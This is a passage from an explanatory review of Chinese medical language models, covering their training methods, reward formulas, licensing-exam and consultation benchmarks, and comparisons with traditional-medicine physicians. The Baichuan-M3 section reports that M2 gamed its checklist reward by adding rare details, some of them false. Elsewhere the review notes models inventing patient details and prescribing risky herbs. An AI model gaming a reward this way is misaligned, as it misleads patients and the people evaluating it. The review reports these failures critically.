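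Zhang and colleagues used only real-world data that were already public. Such data are easy to obtain, but a person who asked a website about a rash has not agreed to have the question used for training. Chinese law allows reasonable use of information that people have made public themselves, though how far this applies to medical questions is debatable. Chen and colleagues go further and say that their sources, mainly textbooks and literature, ensure that no patient-specific data went into HuatuoGPT-II. However, the 142,000 questions came from Huatuo-26M, which includes online consultations.

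Developers can't fully undo a mistake in the training data once they have released a model's weights. If the model has memorised a patient's story, for example, they can delete the dataset and retrain, but they can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### HuatuoGPT: doctors' questions in ChatGPT's prose

Zhang and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of doctors and ChatGPT by fine-tuning their model on about 220,000 items of four types: instructions generated by ChatGPT, conversations generated by ChatGPT, questions answered by real doctors, and conversations with real doctors.

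For the generated conversations, the team set up two copies of ChatGPT, one as the patient and one as the doctor. The "patient" was given the background of a real case, and the "doctor" was given only the final diagnosis. The resulting dialogues are orderly, but because the "doctor" starts with the answer, they show questions that lead to the right diagnosis and little of the uncertainty that a real doctor has to work through. For the real material, the team used a language model to polish the doctors' replies and make them more detailed and friendly.

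After this fine-tuning came reinforcement learning from mixed feedback. The model wrote several answers to a question, and ChatGPT scored them for how informative and coherent they were and for how well their facts agreed with a real doctor's reply. Language models that compare two answers sometimes favour whichever comes first, so the team ran each comparison twice with the order reversed and kept only the consistent verdicts. It used these to train a reward model. The final stage adjusted HuatuoGPT to increase

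$$r = r_{RM} - \lambda \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where r_RM is the reward model's score for an answer. The second term measures how far the model π has moved from π₀, its state after fine-tuning, and λ sets the price of moving. Without that term, the model could drift towards odd answers that happen to please the reward model. No human ranked anything in this stage, and the doctors took part only through replies they had written earlier.

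The team evaluated HuatuoGPT on 100 single questions and 100 patient cases in which ChatGPT played the patient. GPT-4 and three doctors compared the answers of different models, with the doctors seeing half of the cases. HuatuoGPT beat ChatGPT, its teacher, in most comparisons. But when Chen and colleagues tested both models on licensing exams, ChatGPT averaged 44.2% and HuatuoGPT 28.9%. Judges can prefer how a model answers even if it gets far fewer facts right, so a builder who optimises for preference should test knowledge separately.

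### Zhongjing: raw text and doctors' rankings

Yang and colleagues put Zhongjing through all three stages of training. Their fine-tuning set is best known for its 70,000 multi-turn conversations, which cover 14 hospital departments. The patients' messages are real, but GPT-3.5 rewrote the doctors' replies in a uniform, friendly style and expanded some very short exchanges. The team then used the knowledge graph CMeKG to help filter out poor-quality data. The filtering is only as reliable as the graph, whose metformin entry includes two tuberculosis drugs.

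Besides these conversations, they trained on single questions, language exercises such as picking out the medical terms in a text, and general chat. The single questions outnumbered the conversations by about seven to one. The general chat was meant to limit catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of models to lose older abilities when they train on a narrow task.

The medical annotators ranked 20,000 of the model's outputs, half on questions from the training set and half on new ones. When two annotators disagreed, a third expert decided. The ranking criteria put accuracy and patient safety first and a warm tone last.

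The team tested what each stage added by training versions of the model without it and comparing the answers. Continued pretraining helped on every measure, especially professionalism, which covers understanding the patient, explaining clearly and asking questions. Training on rankings mainly made the answers safer and longer, with smaller gains elsewhere. This is better evidence than a comparison between different groups' models, because only one stage changed at a time. The results support the plausible idea that the model gains knowledge from raw text and learns what not to say from rankings.

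Human experts compared the safety of Zhongjing's answers with that of other models' answers on a test that included 200 deliberately hostile or misleading queries. In multi-turn conversations, Zhongjing won 99% of the safety comparisons with HuaTuo. Against ChatGPT, it won 32% and lost 39% in multi-turn conversations, and won 26% and lost 46% on single questions. After all three training stages, the 13-billion-parameter model was much safer than HuaTuo by this measure, but still less safe than ChatGPT, a general commercial model from 2023.

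### HuatuoGPT-II: one stage instead of two

Continued pretraining usually uses raw text in many styles, and fine-tuning then switches abruptly to questions and answers. Chen and colleagues thought the model could forget some of what it had learned at each switch. They turned the raw text into questions and answers too, so that they could combine the two stages into one.

The team began with 1.1 TB of Chinese and English text from encyclopaedias, books, research literature and the web, and filtered it down to 5.25 million medical documents. For each document, ChatGPT wrote a question in Chinese that the text could answer, then answered it using the text as a reference. The team instructed ChatGPT not to reveal that it was using a reference. The answers read naturally, but readers can't tell from them whether a statement came from a textbook, a web page or ChatGPT itself. The team added automatic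 checks to keep the answers close to the source.

If a team simply mixes these pairs with the 142,000 patient questions, the model meets knowledge and conversation in random order. If it trains on one set after the other, the old switch returns. Chen and colleagues chose something in between. At each step, the chance of drawing the next example from source i is

$$P(i) = \frac{n_i \, \beta^{K_i}}{\sum_j n_j \, \beta^{K_j}}$$

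where n_i is the number of unused examples in that source, K_i is its priority, and β controls how much priority matters. Suppose there are 800 textbook examples with priority 1 and 200 conversations with priority 0, and β is 2. The first draw comes from the textbooks with a probability of 1,600/1,800, or 89%. Textbook examples then run out faster. By the time only 20 conversations are left, about 8 textbook examples remain, and the chance has fallen to 16/36, or 44%. The model moves gradually from knowledge to conversation without an abrupt change.

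The best results came with β at about 2. Performance dropped sharply with very high values, which amount to training in sequence, and also with complete mixing. (The paper labels complete mixing β = 0, although in the formula it is β = 1 that makes all priorities equal.)

Chen and colleagues also trained the same base model in the traditional two stages on the same medical material. The one-stage version did better on all six test sets, by 5.3% to 23%. But it learned from text that ChatGPT had rewritten, while the two-stage version got the raw documents, so much of the gain could come from the rewriting. In a further experiment, they found that the rewriting was crucial to the improvement. The one-stage method may still be the better choice for a builder, but it needs a capable model to rewrite millions of documents, and any errors that model adds go into the training data.

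Four licensed physicians compared the 7-billion-parameter version of HuatuoGPT-II with GPT-4. On single questions, they preferred HuatuoGPT-II in 38% of cases and GPT-4 in 24%, and called the rest a tie. The larger version had the highest average score of the models tested on the 2023 national pharmacist exam.

### Knowledge-tuning: look it up, then answer

All of these methods store medical facts in the model's weights, where nobody can inspect or correct them individually. In their follow-up to HuaTuo, Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained the model to retrieve them from a database instead.

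In their example, a five-year-old boy has ear pain and poorer hearing, and his doctor has diagnosed an acute middle-ear infection. The model first names the medical entity in the question, "pediatric acute otitis media", and then the attribute being asked about, "treatment plan". A program uses the two terms to fetch the matching database entry, which lists antibiotics, local treatment and observation among the options, and amoxicillin among the drugs. The model then uses the entry to write an answer, which advises observing the child at first and considering antibiotics if he is no better after 48 hours. The user gets both the answer and the entry and can compare them.

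Training covers each step that the model performs, and the total loss is the sum

$$L = L_{entity} + L_{attribute} + L_{response} + L_{direct}$$

The last term trains the model to answer without an entry, for cases where the lookup finds nothing. The training data came from cMedKnowQA, the group's set of 7,449 expert-checked questions, each with its answer and the relevant entry. The entries came from CMeKG and from DingXiang Doctor, a Chinese health website.

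The best version, built on Bloom, named the right entity for 86.7% of questions and fetched the right entry for 71.4%. BM25, a standard search method that matches words, managed 54.9%. Plain fine-tuning had barely changed the experts' scores, but the lookup raised them considerably:

| Bloom version | Helpfulness (1–3) | Harmlessness (1–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.82 | 1.83 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.81 | 1.88 |
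| Knowledge-tuning, all answers | 2.41 | 2.42 |
| Knowledge-tuning, right entry found | 2.72 | 2.57 |

With the right entry, a model of about 7 billion weights matched ChatGPT. Answers based on a wrong or missing entry must have been much worse. If the 71.4% figure also applies to the questions the experts rated, these answers averaged about 1.6 for helpfulness, below the original model, and about 2.0 for harmlessness. The raters also judged answers against the same entries the model was looking up, which favours this method.

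The lookup doesn't guarantee that everything in an answer has a source. The printed entry for ear infections has no 48-hour rule, so the model must have supplied it. The lookup also doesn't protect against errors in the database. A knowledge-tuned model that receives the faulty metformin entry could repeat it. But a pharmacist could notice the error in the displayed source, and someone could fix the entry in a minute without retraining the model.

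### Rewarding reasoning and whole consultations

From late 2024, reinforcement learning replaced much of the imitation used in training. HuatuoGPT-o1 was trained on about 40,000 difficult exam questions that the team had rewritten as open questions with one short correct answer each. A stronger model searched for chains of reasoning that reached the right answer, including some that corrected earlier mistakes, and HuatuoGPT-o1 first learned to imitate these. It then worked on further questions by itself and received a reward when a checking model judged its final answer correct. This method doesn't need an expert to write out the reasoning, but it works only for questions with one right answer, which excludes questions like "What should I do about my mother's dizziness?"

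Baichuan's models replace the single answer with a checklist. The company's M2, from 2025, talked to simulated patients based on real clinical cases. In *Baichuan-M3* (2026), Dou, Yang and colleagues describe how the next model's rewards worked. Each case comes with criteria, and each criterion i has a weight w_i between −10 and 10, negative for things the model should avoid. A language model acting as judge sets a_i to 1 if the reply meets the criterion and to 0 if not. The reward is

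$$R_{task} = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i - \sum_{i:\,w_i<0} w_i}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. Take a man with crushing chest pain and three invented criteria: tells him to call an ambulance (+10), asks whether the pain spreads to his arm (+6), and tells him it is probably indigestion (−8). A reply that does the first two and avoids the third gets (16 + 8)/24 = 1. One that mentions the ambulance but also blames indigestion gets (10 − 8 + 8)/24 = 0.42. One that does none of the three gets 8/24 = 0.33, because it avoided the penalty. So the dangerous mixed message scores only a little higher than saying nothing useful, and everything depends on how well the criteria and weights reflect medical priorities.

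M2 had practised on fragments of dialogue. M3 trained on consultations that averaged about 21 turns, according to *ResidencyRL* (2026), a paper on a related training method. In a conversation of that length, one overall score can't show the model which turn was at fault. Dou and colleagues therefore multiply the score by a factor γ for each turn, close to 0.1 for a serious fault such as repeating a question and close to 0.9 for stiff wording. The signal for turn j is

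$$A_j = \frac{\gamma_j R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the average and spread of the scores from several attempts at the same case. If the consultation scored 0.8, the average was 0.7 and the spread 0.1, then a faultless turn gets +1. A turn that repeated a question gets (0.08 − 0.7)/0.1 = −6.2. Training strongly discourages that turn and leaves the rest of a good consultation alone.

The checklists led M2 to add increasingly rare details to satisfy more criteria, and some of those details were false. For M3, the team added a second check, in which one model splits the reply into separate claims and another searches medical sources to see whether each is supported, refuted or uncertain. Refuted and uncertain claims reduce the reward, but only for replies that already score well on the task. The penalty is almost zero at a task score of 0.75 and applies in full at 0.95.

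Penalties for false claims are lightest in the cases that the model handles worst, because strict penalties from the start can train a model to say as little as possible. These may well be the difficult cases where a patient most needs accurate facts. The search also takes a lot of resources, so the system reuses earlier verdicts on claims with similar wording. This can treat claims with slightly different doses as the same, although a small difference in dose is critical for some drugs. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that doses can be confused in this way and rely on a later step to reduce the effect.

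In the ablation, adding the factual check cut the share of M3's claims that were refuted from 4.68% to 2.45%, and the share that were uncertain from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. The team also asked the model about the same facts separately. About 45% of the remaining refuted claims matched its answers, so they came from wrong knowledge, which this kind of training doesn't correct.

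*Baichuan-M4* (2026), by the company and a group at Tsinghua University, brings back the lookup on a much larger scale. The model searches clinical guidelines, drug regulators' announcements and more than 40 million biomedical records, and cites what it finds. It also keeps a record of each patient between visits. Training rewards it for finishing a consultation quickly, but only if the medical quality passes a threshold, so that it doesn't save time by skipping questions. Separate software blocks actions the model isn't permitted to take.

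The company gives M4's hallucination rate as 3.3%, barely below M3's 3.5%. It calls M4 "clinical-grade", meaning ready for use under a physician's supervision, but warns that the system may still miss urgent conditions or suggest unsuitable drugs. The company continues to train M4 on failed cases, follow-up questions and doctors' corrections from its users, after automatic de-identification and expert review. This is a good way to find rare errors, but the company does not say whether patients have agreed to it.

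### Which weights are open

Anyone can download HuatuoGPT, Zhongjing, HuatuoGPT-II and HuatuoGPT-o1. Wang, Zhao and colleagues announced the release of their knowledge-tuning dataset. Baichuan published the weights of its first three medical models, M1, M2 and M3. Others have built on M1, for example iheallab with *Clin REACT 14B*, a clinical model from 2026. M2 and M3 have the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. The M4 paper gives no download link and names no base model, so outsiders can't run the system themselves or tell what it inherited from an earlier model.

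The open models also differ in the hardware they need. Baichuan says a compressed version of M2 runs on a single gaming graphics card. M3 has 235 billion weights, and Baichuan's sample command spreads it over eight processors. A large hospital can afford that hardware, but a village clinic probably can't.

### Other languages

Developers of multilingual medical models face the same choice between local and translated material. Apollo (2024), from the Shenzhen group, is a family of small open models for English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi. Its developers collected medical text in each language. BiMediX (2024), from a university in Abu Dhabi, covers Arabic and English. Its developers translated much of their English data into Arabic and had people correct the results. Both approaches produced models that did well against larger ones, which suggests that medical knowledge can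 transfer between languages if the model has had enough training in each. Without that training, little transfers. In the tests from *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Baichuan-M2 scored 76% in English and 67% in Chinese, but 22% in Swahili and 17% in Zulu.

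## Testing medical knowledge and consultation skill in Chinese

The HuaTuo team asked five annotators to rate the model's answers, which is slow and hard for others to repeat. Later teams have relied heavily on multiple-choice questions from China's licensing exams, because a computer can mark thousands of them in minutes. An exam score shows how often a model picks the right answer from a list, but not whether it would ask a patient about chest pain before recommending an antacid. More realistic tests that use free answers or whole conversations can show that, but they are much harder to mark.

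### Licensing exams

CMExam is a set of 68,119 questions from past papers of China's national exam for doctors. According to *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023), the team collected 96,161 questions from the internet, then removed duplicates and questions that needed a picture or table. Each question has five options. About 97% have one right answer, and the rest have several. The team also recorded how often people had answered each question correctly, and the average was 71.6%.

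Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compiled another test set, *CMB*, entirely from Chinese material, including traditional medicine. They argued that translated English questions can be unsuitable for China, where many patients use traditional medicine.

The first CMExam results were poor for the early Chinese medical models. The CMExam team also fine-tuned several models on the part of the set reserved for training, about 54,000 questions, and tested them again:

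| Model | As released | After training on CMExam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.6% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.4% | – |
| ChatGLM-6B | 26.3% | 45.3% |
| HuaTuo | 12.9% | 28.6% |
| Alpaca | 8.5% | 21.1% |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.4% | 18.3% |

HuaTuo scored higher than LLaMA, its base model, but lower than the 19% or so expected from always picking one option at random. The paper gives the random score as 3.1%, which is about 1 in 31, and there are 31 ways to choose one or more of five options. HuaTuo's low score suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. DoctorGLM has no score because it could not return an option when prompted. So these early scores measure both medical knowledge and the ability to follow instructions.

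Training on similar questions more than doubled HuaTuo's score and brought ChatGLM close to GPT-3.5. ChatGLM improved most on the questions that people found easy, where its score rose from 31.4% to 61.5%, but on the hardest ones its score fell from 15.8% to 12.2%.

CMExam also asked the models to explain their answers and scored the explanations with Bleu, the word-matching measure. On one version of Bleu, HuaTuo scored 29.04 after fine-tuning and GPT-4 scored 0.17. GPT-4's explanations were reasonable but short, so the gap is due more to how Bleu scores text than to the models' abilities.

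By the end of 2023, specialised models had caught up with general ones in Chinese. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the larger HuatuoGPT-II scored 69.0% on CMExam, ahead of the general models Qwen-14B-Chat (63.6%) and ChatGPT (46.5%). The first HuatuoGPT scored 31.1%. On MedQA, a set of English exam questions, ChatGPT still led HuatuoGPT-II by 52.2% to 45.7%.

Even a perfect exam score would leave much untested. The questions supply every relevant fact and list the right answer among the options, so the model never has to find out that a patient is pregnant or come up with an answer itself. The scoring also treats a wrong answer about a fatal dose the same as one about a licensing regulation.

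### Questions the model has seen before

Old exam questions and their answers are also easy to find online, so they may be in a model's pretraining data. This is called contamination, and it inflates the model's score. Outsiders can rarely check for it because developers seldom publish that data.

Developers can also include similar questions in the training data on purpose. Hua and colleagues list "benchmark-derived" data as 4.3% of the raw text for Lingdan-V2, their model for traditional medicine, and licensing questions among its fine-tuning sources. This is legitimate if the test questions themselves are excluded. But training on similar questions alone added 19 points to ChatGLM's CMExam score, so a model trained this way has an advantage over one that was not.

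For HuatuoGPT-II, Chen and colleagues tried a simple remedy, which was to use an exam that did not yet exist when they collected their data. They stopped collecting on 7 October 2023, and China held its national pharmacist exam on 21 October. (The paper puts the exam before the cut-off, but its own dates show the reverse.) The exam has one track for pharmacy and one for traditional Chinese pharmacy:

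| Model | Pharmacy | Traditional pharmacy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-II (13B) | 52.9 | 51.6 | 52.3 |
| ERNIE Bot | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 52.7 | 47.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4 | 57.3 | 38.8 | 48.1 |
| ChatGPT | 41.2 | 31.2 | 36.2 |

HuatuoGPT-II had the highest average score, but only because of its score in traditional pharmacy, where it was level with ERNIE Bot, a general model from the Chinese company Baidu. GPT-4 was ahead in ordinary pharmacy.

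The new exam also helps check whether HuatuoGPT-II had memorised CMExam questions. If it had, its score should have fallen more than other models' scores on the new paper. The larger version's average was 24% below its CMExam score and the smaller version's was 28% below, compared with 22% for ChatGPT and 21% for Qwen-14B-Chat. Most of the drop therefore probably came from the new exam being harder, with memorisation or exam practice having at most a modest effect. The comparison is rough because one exam is for pharmacists and the other is for doctors.

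A new exam is a reliable test for only one generation of models, because its questions soon appear online and the next generation can train on them. The 2023 result and the models it covers are now out of date.

Licensing exam questions have since become too easy to separate the strongest models. Hua and colleagues tested several models on a set about traditional medicine. Among general models, Baichuan2-13B-Chat, from 2023, scored 50.1%, and DeepSeek-V3.1, from 2025, scored 95.5%. GPT-5 scored 87.6%, and the team's own Lingdan-V2 scored 91.7%. On 400 questions chosen for difficulty, DeepSeek-V3.1 still scored 81.0%, while Lingdan-V2 scored 67.0%.

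### Marking a free answer with a checklist

Patients don't offer five options. To mark a free answer, a test can use a rubric, a weighted checklist like the ones in Baichuan-M3's training. OpenAI's HealthBench works this way. Physicians write the criteria, and another language model, the LLM judge, decides which ones the answer meets. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total points of the criteria met}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

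Suppose a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Three invented criteria might be: warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding (+5), suggests a safer painkiller (+3), and gives her a dose of ibuprofen to take (−4). An answer that warns about bleeding but then says that 400 mg now and again is fine meets the first and third criteria. Its score is

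$$\frac{5 - 4}{5 + 3} = 12.5\%$$

An answer that says nothing useful meets none of the criteria and gets 0%, so it scores lower than the contradictory answer. Baichuan-M3's reward formula would rank the two answers the same way, but it would give the contradictory answer 42% and the other 33%, so percentages from different rubrics can't be compared.

A high rubric score can also hide a dangerous sentence in a long answer. If the rubric had five more criteria worth 5 points each, on topics such as ice, rest and when to see a doctor, and the answer met all five, it would score (30 − 4)/33, or 79%, and still contain the dose of ibuprofen. A developer who cares about safety should therefore publish how often answers met the negative criteria, as well as the average score.

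Rubrics are still a great improvement on exams. They can reward a model for asking a question or sending a patient to hospital, and penalise omissions, which the safety scale for HuaTuo could miss. But as Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TeleMedBench*, HealthBench scores only the next reply in a prewritten conversation, so a model can earn a point for asking where it hurts, but the test ends before the patient answers.

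### A whole online consultation

Zhu and colleagues at Ant Group, the company behind LingSante, published TeleMedBench in November 2026. It tests the whole consultation, from the patient's first message to the doctor's final note. Of its 996 cases, 417 are real Chinese online consultations, which remain private, and 579 come from English case reports and teaching material.

In one of the Chinese cases, a patient who has had kidney cancer surgery asks whether postponing a scan could delay finding a recurrence. When the doctor proposes more frequent CT scans, the patient starts to worry about radiation. To handle the consultation well, the doctor has to justify the plan, address both worries, order the scans and record the follow-up.

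A language model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, plays the patient from a script. The script contains the medical facts, a personality and a list of things to bring up at particular moments. The model under test plays the doctor. It can open the patient's documents, ask for a simple self-examination, prescribe, refer and schedule a follow-up, all in simulated software. LLM judges then mark three areas:

- *Clinical decisions* cover the diagnosis, tests, medicines, procedures, referral and follow-up. Other language models drafted the reference answers, and at least two physicians reviewed each case.
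- *Consultation quality* covers whether the doctor dealt with the patient's concerns and gave accurate information.
- *Tool use* covers whether the orders and the note match the conversation and have the right form.

A consultation passes overall only if it passes in all three. On the English cases, these are some of the results:

| Model | Clinical decisions | Consultation quality | Tool use | Overall |
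|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra (high) | 30.2% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 (max) | 33.5% | 87.1% | 67.0% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (high) | 41.6% | 78.9% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude-Opus-5 (max) | 41.7% | 78.2% | 12.6% | 4.0% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash (high) | 43.1% | 36.9% | 4.6% | 0.4% |

No model passed more than 25.0% of the private Chinese cases overall.

The overall score is easy to misread. It rose fivefold from Claude-Opus-5 to Claude-Opus-5.5, even though the score for clinical decisions fell by 8 points. The newer model was much better at using tools, especially at writing the final note in the required form, which it did in 86% of consultations, compared with 17% for the older model. That improvement matters to a hospital that wants reliable records, but the clinical decision score is a better guide to whether a patient would get the right drug.

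Every model scores low in that column, partly because failing any one of the six parts means failing the whole area. GPT-6-Astra passed on referral in 86% of cases, on diagnosis in 67%, and on medicines in only 43%. Almost every model failed on medicines more often than it passed. The English cases are also harder than ordinary practice, since journals prefer to publish unusual ones, and the reference answers can't include every reasonable plan.

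Models that asked more questions and wrote more tended to make better clinical decisions, but they also made serious mistakes more often. Qwen3.8-Max asked about 23 questions per consultation and wrote some 16,000 characters, around twice as much as GPT-6-Astra. It made at least one moderately misleading or potentially harmful statement in 8.8% of consultations, compared with 0.2% for GPT-6-Astra and over half for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. Zhu and colleagues caution that the link doesn't prove that thoroughness causes errors, because longer replies contain more claims, although the number of wrong claims matters more to a patient than the reason for them.

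Small differences between the top scores mean little, because GPT-6-Astra's overall score varied by about a point when Zhu and colleagues ran it three times on the text-only version. Their main comparison includes no human doctors, so it doesn't show whether 23% is far below what a competent physician would score. The patients are simulated, and the software doesn't check prescriptions for allergies or drug interactions, although the judges mark the choice of medicines. All 12 model families in the comparison are general-purpose, so it leaves out Chinese medical models, including Ant Group's own.

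### Traditional medicine, where experts disagree

Every test described so far depends on somebody knowing the right answer. In traditional Chinese medicine that is often doubtful, because two experienced practitioners may see the same patient and prescribe different herbs. A practitioner examines the tongue, listens, asks questions and feels the pulse, then identifies a "syndrome", a pattern of imbalance that determines the herbal formula.

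*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, from September 2026, is the most thorough comparison of models with practitioners. The researchers collected 349 outpatient cases from 62 hospitals and used 60 of them. The cases had never been published, which lowers the risk that the models had seen them in training. Sixteen models each wrote a report on every case. Sixty physicians, with an average of 13.5 years in practice, each wrote reports on six cases, so every case had six human reports.

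Five senior experts then scored the reports from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. They scored the traditional diagnosis, the syndrome, the Western diagnosis, the principle of treatment, the formula, its ingredients, their amounts, the directions for use and the advice to the patient.

The strongest general models outscored the physicians. DeepSeek-R1 scored an average of 0.67 points higher, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 scored 0.63 higher. DeepSeek-R1's report scored above the physicians' average in 58 of the 60 cases. The models' lead was largest in advice and directions for use, where several were more than a point ahead, and smaller in the principle of treatment.

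In a side experiment, seven junior physicians assessed the cases alone and then again with DeepSeek's suggestions. Their scores rose by 0.84 points, though some of the increase may have come from seeing the same case twice.

There are two reasons to discount the models' victory somewhat. Busy doctors write brief advice while models write a page, and the gaps were largest in the two areas where length helps most. The physicians were also not an ideal match for the cases. They could state which cases they preferred, but 11 of the 60 were paediatricians and the youngest patient was 26. Another 18 specialised in massage or acupuncture.

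The experts also disagreed about what a good prescription was. The study gives a reliability of 0.668 for their average score on the physicians' prescriptions, where 1 would be perfect. For one expert alone the figure is lower. With five raters, the standard conversion is

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\rho_5}{5 - 4\rho_5} = \frac{0.668}{5 - 2.672} \approx 0.29$$

So one expert's opinion of a colleague's prescription poorly predicts another expert's opinion of it. The same calculation gives 0.65 for the models' prescriptions. The difference is probably partly because the models ranged from excellent to hopeless, and experts can easily agree about a hopeless prescription.

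### What a written report leaves out

None of the nine scores covers toxicity or interactions with other drugs. An expert could mark a report down for a dangerous herb under ingredients or amounts, but averaging would reduce the effect. A report with a 1 for ingredients and 5s for everything else would still average 4.6.

Traditional prescriptions can be dangerous because some standard herbs are poisonous if prepared wrongly, and many patients also take Western drugs. The models' prescriptions tended to contain more herbs than the physicians', in larger total amounts. They included liquorice root more often, by 26 percentage points, and also salvia root. Large amounts of liquorice can lower a patient's potassium, which is dangerous with the heart drug digoxin, and salvia can strengthen the effect of warfarin. When models and physicians both prescribed bupleurum root, the models gave 7.6 grams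 more on average. Some models also prescribed pangolin scales or antelope horn, which come from protected animals.

Physicians were not always more cautious than the models. They prescribed aconite, a highly toxic root that needs careful processing, slightly more often. Someone would have to check each prescription against the patient's other medicines, kidney function and possible pregnancy to judge which were safer.

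The models also added details that were not in the case. For a patient with kidney disease, GPT-5 added an irregular heartbeat and a history of taking blood thinners. For a patient with a cough, Gemini 2.5 Pro added insomnia and then prescribed a sedative herb for it. A physician with the patient in the room could spot such an addition, but a reader who sees only the report can't, because it fits the rest of the text.

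A written report also reflects a single point in time. The physicians often planned to follow up and adjust the prescription based on the patient's response, while the models tended to give a fixed conclusion.

### Exam keys and matching herbs

Exams avoid the disagreement because each question has one official answer. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) collects 38,279 questions from licensing material for traditional medicine, some of which were answered by 101 licensed practitioners. On the 4,801 questions that three practitioners each answered, their majority vote was correct 64.9% of the time. The practitioners spent a median of 23.5 seconds per question, so 64.9% is a low estimate of what they could score under exam conditions.

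Nine of the 29 models beat that figure, all of them from the Qwen family. The test covered only open models with up to 14.8 billion weights and didn't let them reason before answering, so it doesn't show how the strongest models would do. The results are further evidence of how much the base model matters. Google's Gemma-3-12B scored 39.6% on the full set, while a Qwen2 model an eighth of its size scored 60.8%.

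Different questions were hard for the models and the practitioners. On the 616 questions that all three practitioners got wrong, Qwen2-7B scored 87.3%, slightly above its average. This could be because the questions were in its training data, or because it recalls obscure textbook facts better than people do. The answer key may also differ from medical practice on some of these questions.

Qwen2-7B was wrong on about 13% of the questions, and the practitioners' majority answer was right on just under two thirds of those, about the same share as on all questions. If that carried over to real cases, a practitioner supervising the model could catch about two thirds of its errors by working out each answer independently. One who only read the model's confident answer might catch fewer.

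Hua and colleagues faced the same disagreement when they trained Lingdan-V2 to prescribe. They rewarded the model for matching the herbs that a real doctor had chosen:

$$r = \frac{2m}{n_{pred} + n_{ref}}$$

Here n_pred is the number of herbs in the model's prescription, n_ref is the number in the doctor's, and m is the number that match. If the doctor chose 12 herbs and the model chose 10, 6 of which match, the reward is 12/22, or 0.55. Replacing one of the model's four unmatched herbs with a poisonous one would not change the reward. The formula is useful for training but is a poor measure of safety, because it measures how closely a prescription matches one doctor's.

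Differences between the doctors also interfered with the training. The reward improved most when the examples came from a single physician, less with five, and less again with 10 and 20. Hua and colleagues settled on six sources, so the finished model has partly learned the habits of six practitioners, which other doctors may not share.

### Does specialised tuning still beat a strong general model?

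In 2023, specialised models often did better than general ones, at least on traditional medicine. HuatuoGPT-II scored 13 points higher than GPT-4 in the traditional track of the pharmacist exam. Since then, general models have learned much more Chinese medicine from their ordinary training, and the specialised models' remaining advantages are narrower.

The best evidence for specialised tuning comes from tasks with a fixed form and plenty of local records. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LingLan*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B with LoRA on records of traditional consultations, including descriptions of tongue and pulse. Training took 12 hours on gaming hardware. Their model, LingLan-14B, has no connection with the benchmark of the same name that Hua and colleagues used. These are the results beside those of the best general model in each test:

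| Task | Specialised model | Best general model |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from consultation records (accuracy) | LingLan-14B, 62.7% | Qwen3-32B, 33.2% |
| Matching doctors' herbs, stomach and digestive cases (0–100) | Lingdan-V2, 52.8 | Qwen3-8B, 34.2 |
| Matching doctors' herbs, public benchmark (0–100) | Lingdan-V2, 37.0 | Qwen3-235B, 32.7 |
| Traditional licensing questions (accuracy) | Lingdan-V2, 91.7% | DeepSeek-V3.1, 95.5% |

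The advantage shrinks as the test moves away from the training data. LingLan-14B's test cases were a fifth of the collection that also supplied its training cases, so the model had learned how those records are worded and which labels they use. General models often gave broader answers, which the scoring counted as wrong. Lingdan-V2's largest lead was on stomach and digestive cases, and a specialist in that field had supplied more than half of the original cases for its reinforcement learning. The general models in that test were also fairly small. Lingdan-V2's lead fell to about 4 points on the public benchmark, where it was compared with much larger models.

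Most of Lingdan-V2's improvement on the stomach cases came from reinforcement learning on prescriptions. The earlier training on traditional medicine in general, which comprised continued pretraining on 16.6 billion tokens and fine-tuning on 7.7 million examples, raised the score only from the 33.3 of the original Qwen3-14B to 35.1. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 52.8, mainly because the model named more of the doctor's herbs.

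The comparison with physicians is the strongest opposing evidence. Three of the four specialised models it tested came last, below the physicians. BianCang, a model built on Qwen2.5, diagnosed a wasting disease of the lungs in 42 of 60 cases, including one of kidney disease and one of breast cancer that had spread. HuatuoGPT-II prescribed the same decoction in 32 cases and diagnosed acute hepatitis in a woman with a late period and polycystic ovaries.

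Yet in the tests by Hua and colleagues, a 14-billion-weight version of BianCang scored 91.2% on the licensing questions and beat Lingdan-V2 on the difficult ones. The physician study doesn't say which size of BianCang it used, and a long report in a fixed format may have hurt the model's performance. Still, BianCang models did very well on the exam and very badly on outpatients, which is a strong reason not to choose a medical model by its exam score.

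The fourth specialised model, BenCao, which the study's own team built on the general model GPT-4o, did better than the physicians and slightly better than GPT-4o, but worse than the newer general models. So tuning can improve a strong base model, but a team that takes a year to do it may find that the next general model is better.

The results favour specialised tuning where a hospital has a narrow task, good records and a clear idea of the right output. For general medical knowledge and advice, a strong general model is now the better starting point, and is often better used without specialised tuning. The comparison is incomplete because the physician study used models available by September 2025, and TeleMedBench, which used newer ones, did not include specialised models.

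### Tests of last year's models

Such delays are normal. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, an index of medical papers. For each paper that named a model, they measured the time between the release of the newest model it named and the paper's publication. The average grew from about four months (1.33 quarters) to about eighteen (6.08 quarters).

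Some growth was inevitable because old models keep ageing. If researchers had kept studying the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average would have reached almost 11 quarters. Switching to newer models offset only a little over half of the ageing. Randomised trials were among the furthest behind, mostly because they tested model families that developers had stopped updating.

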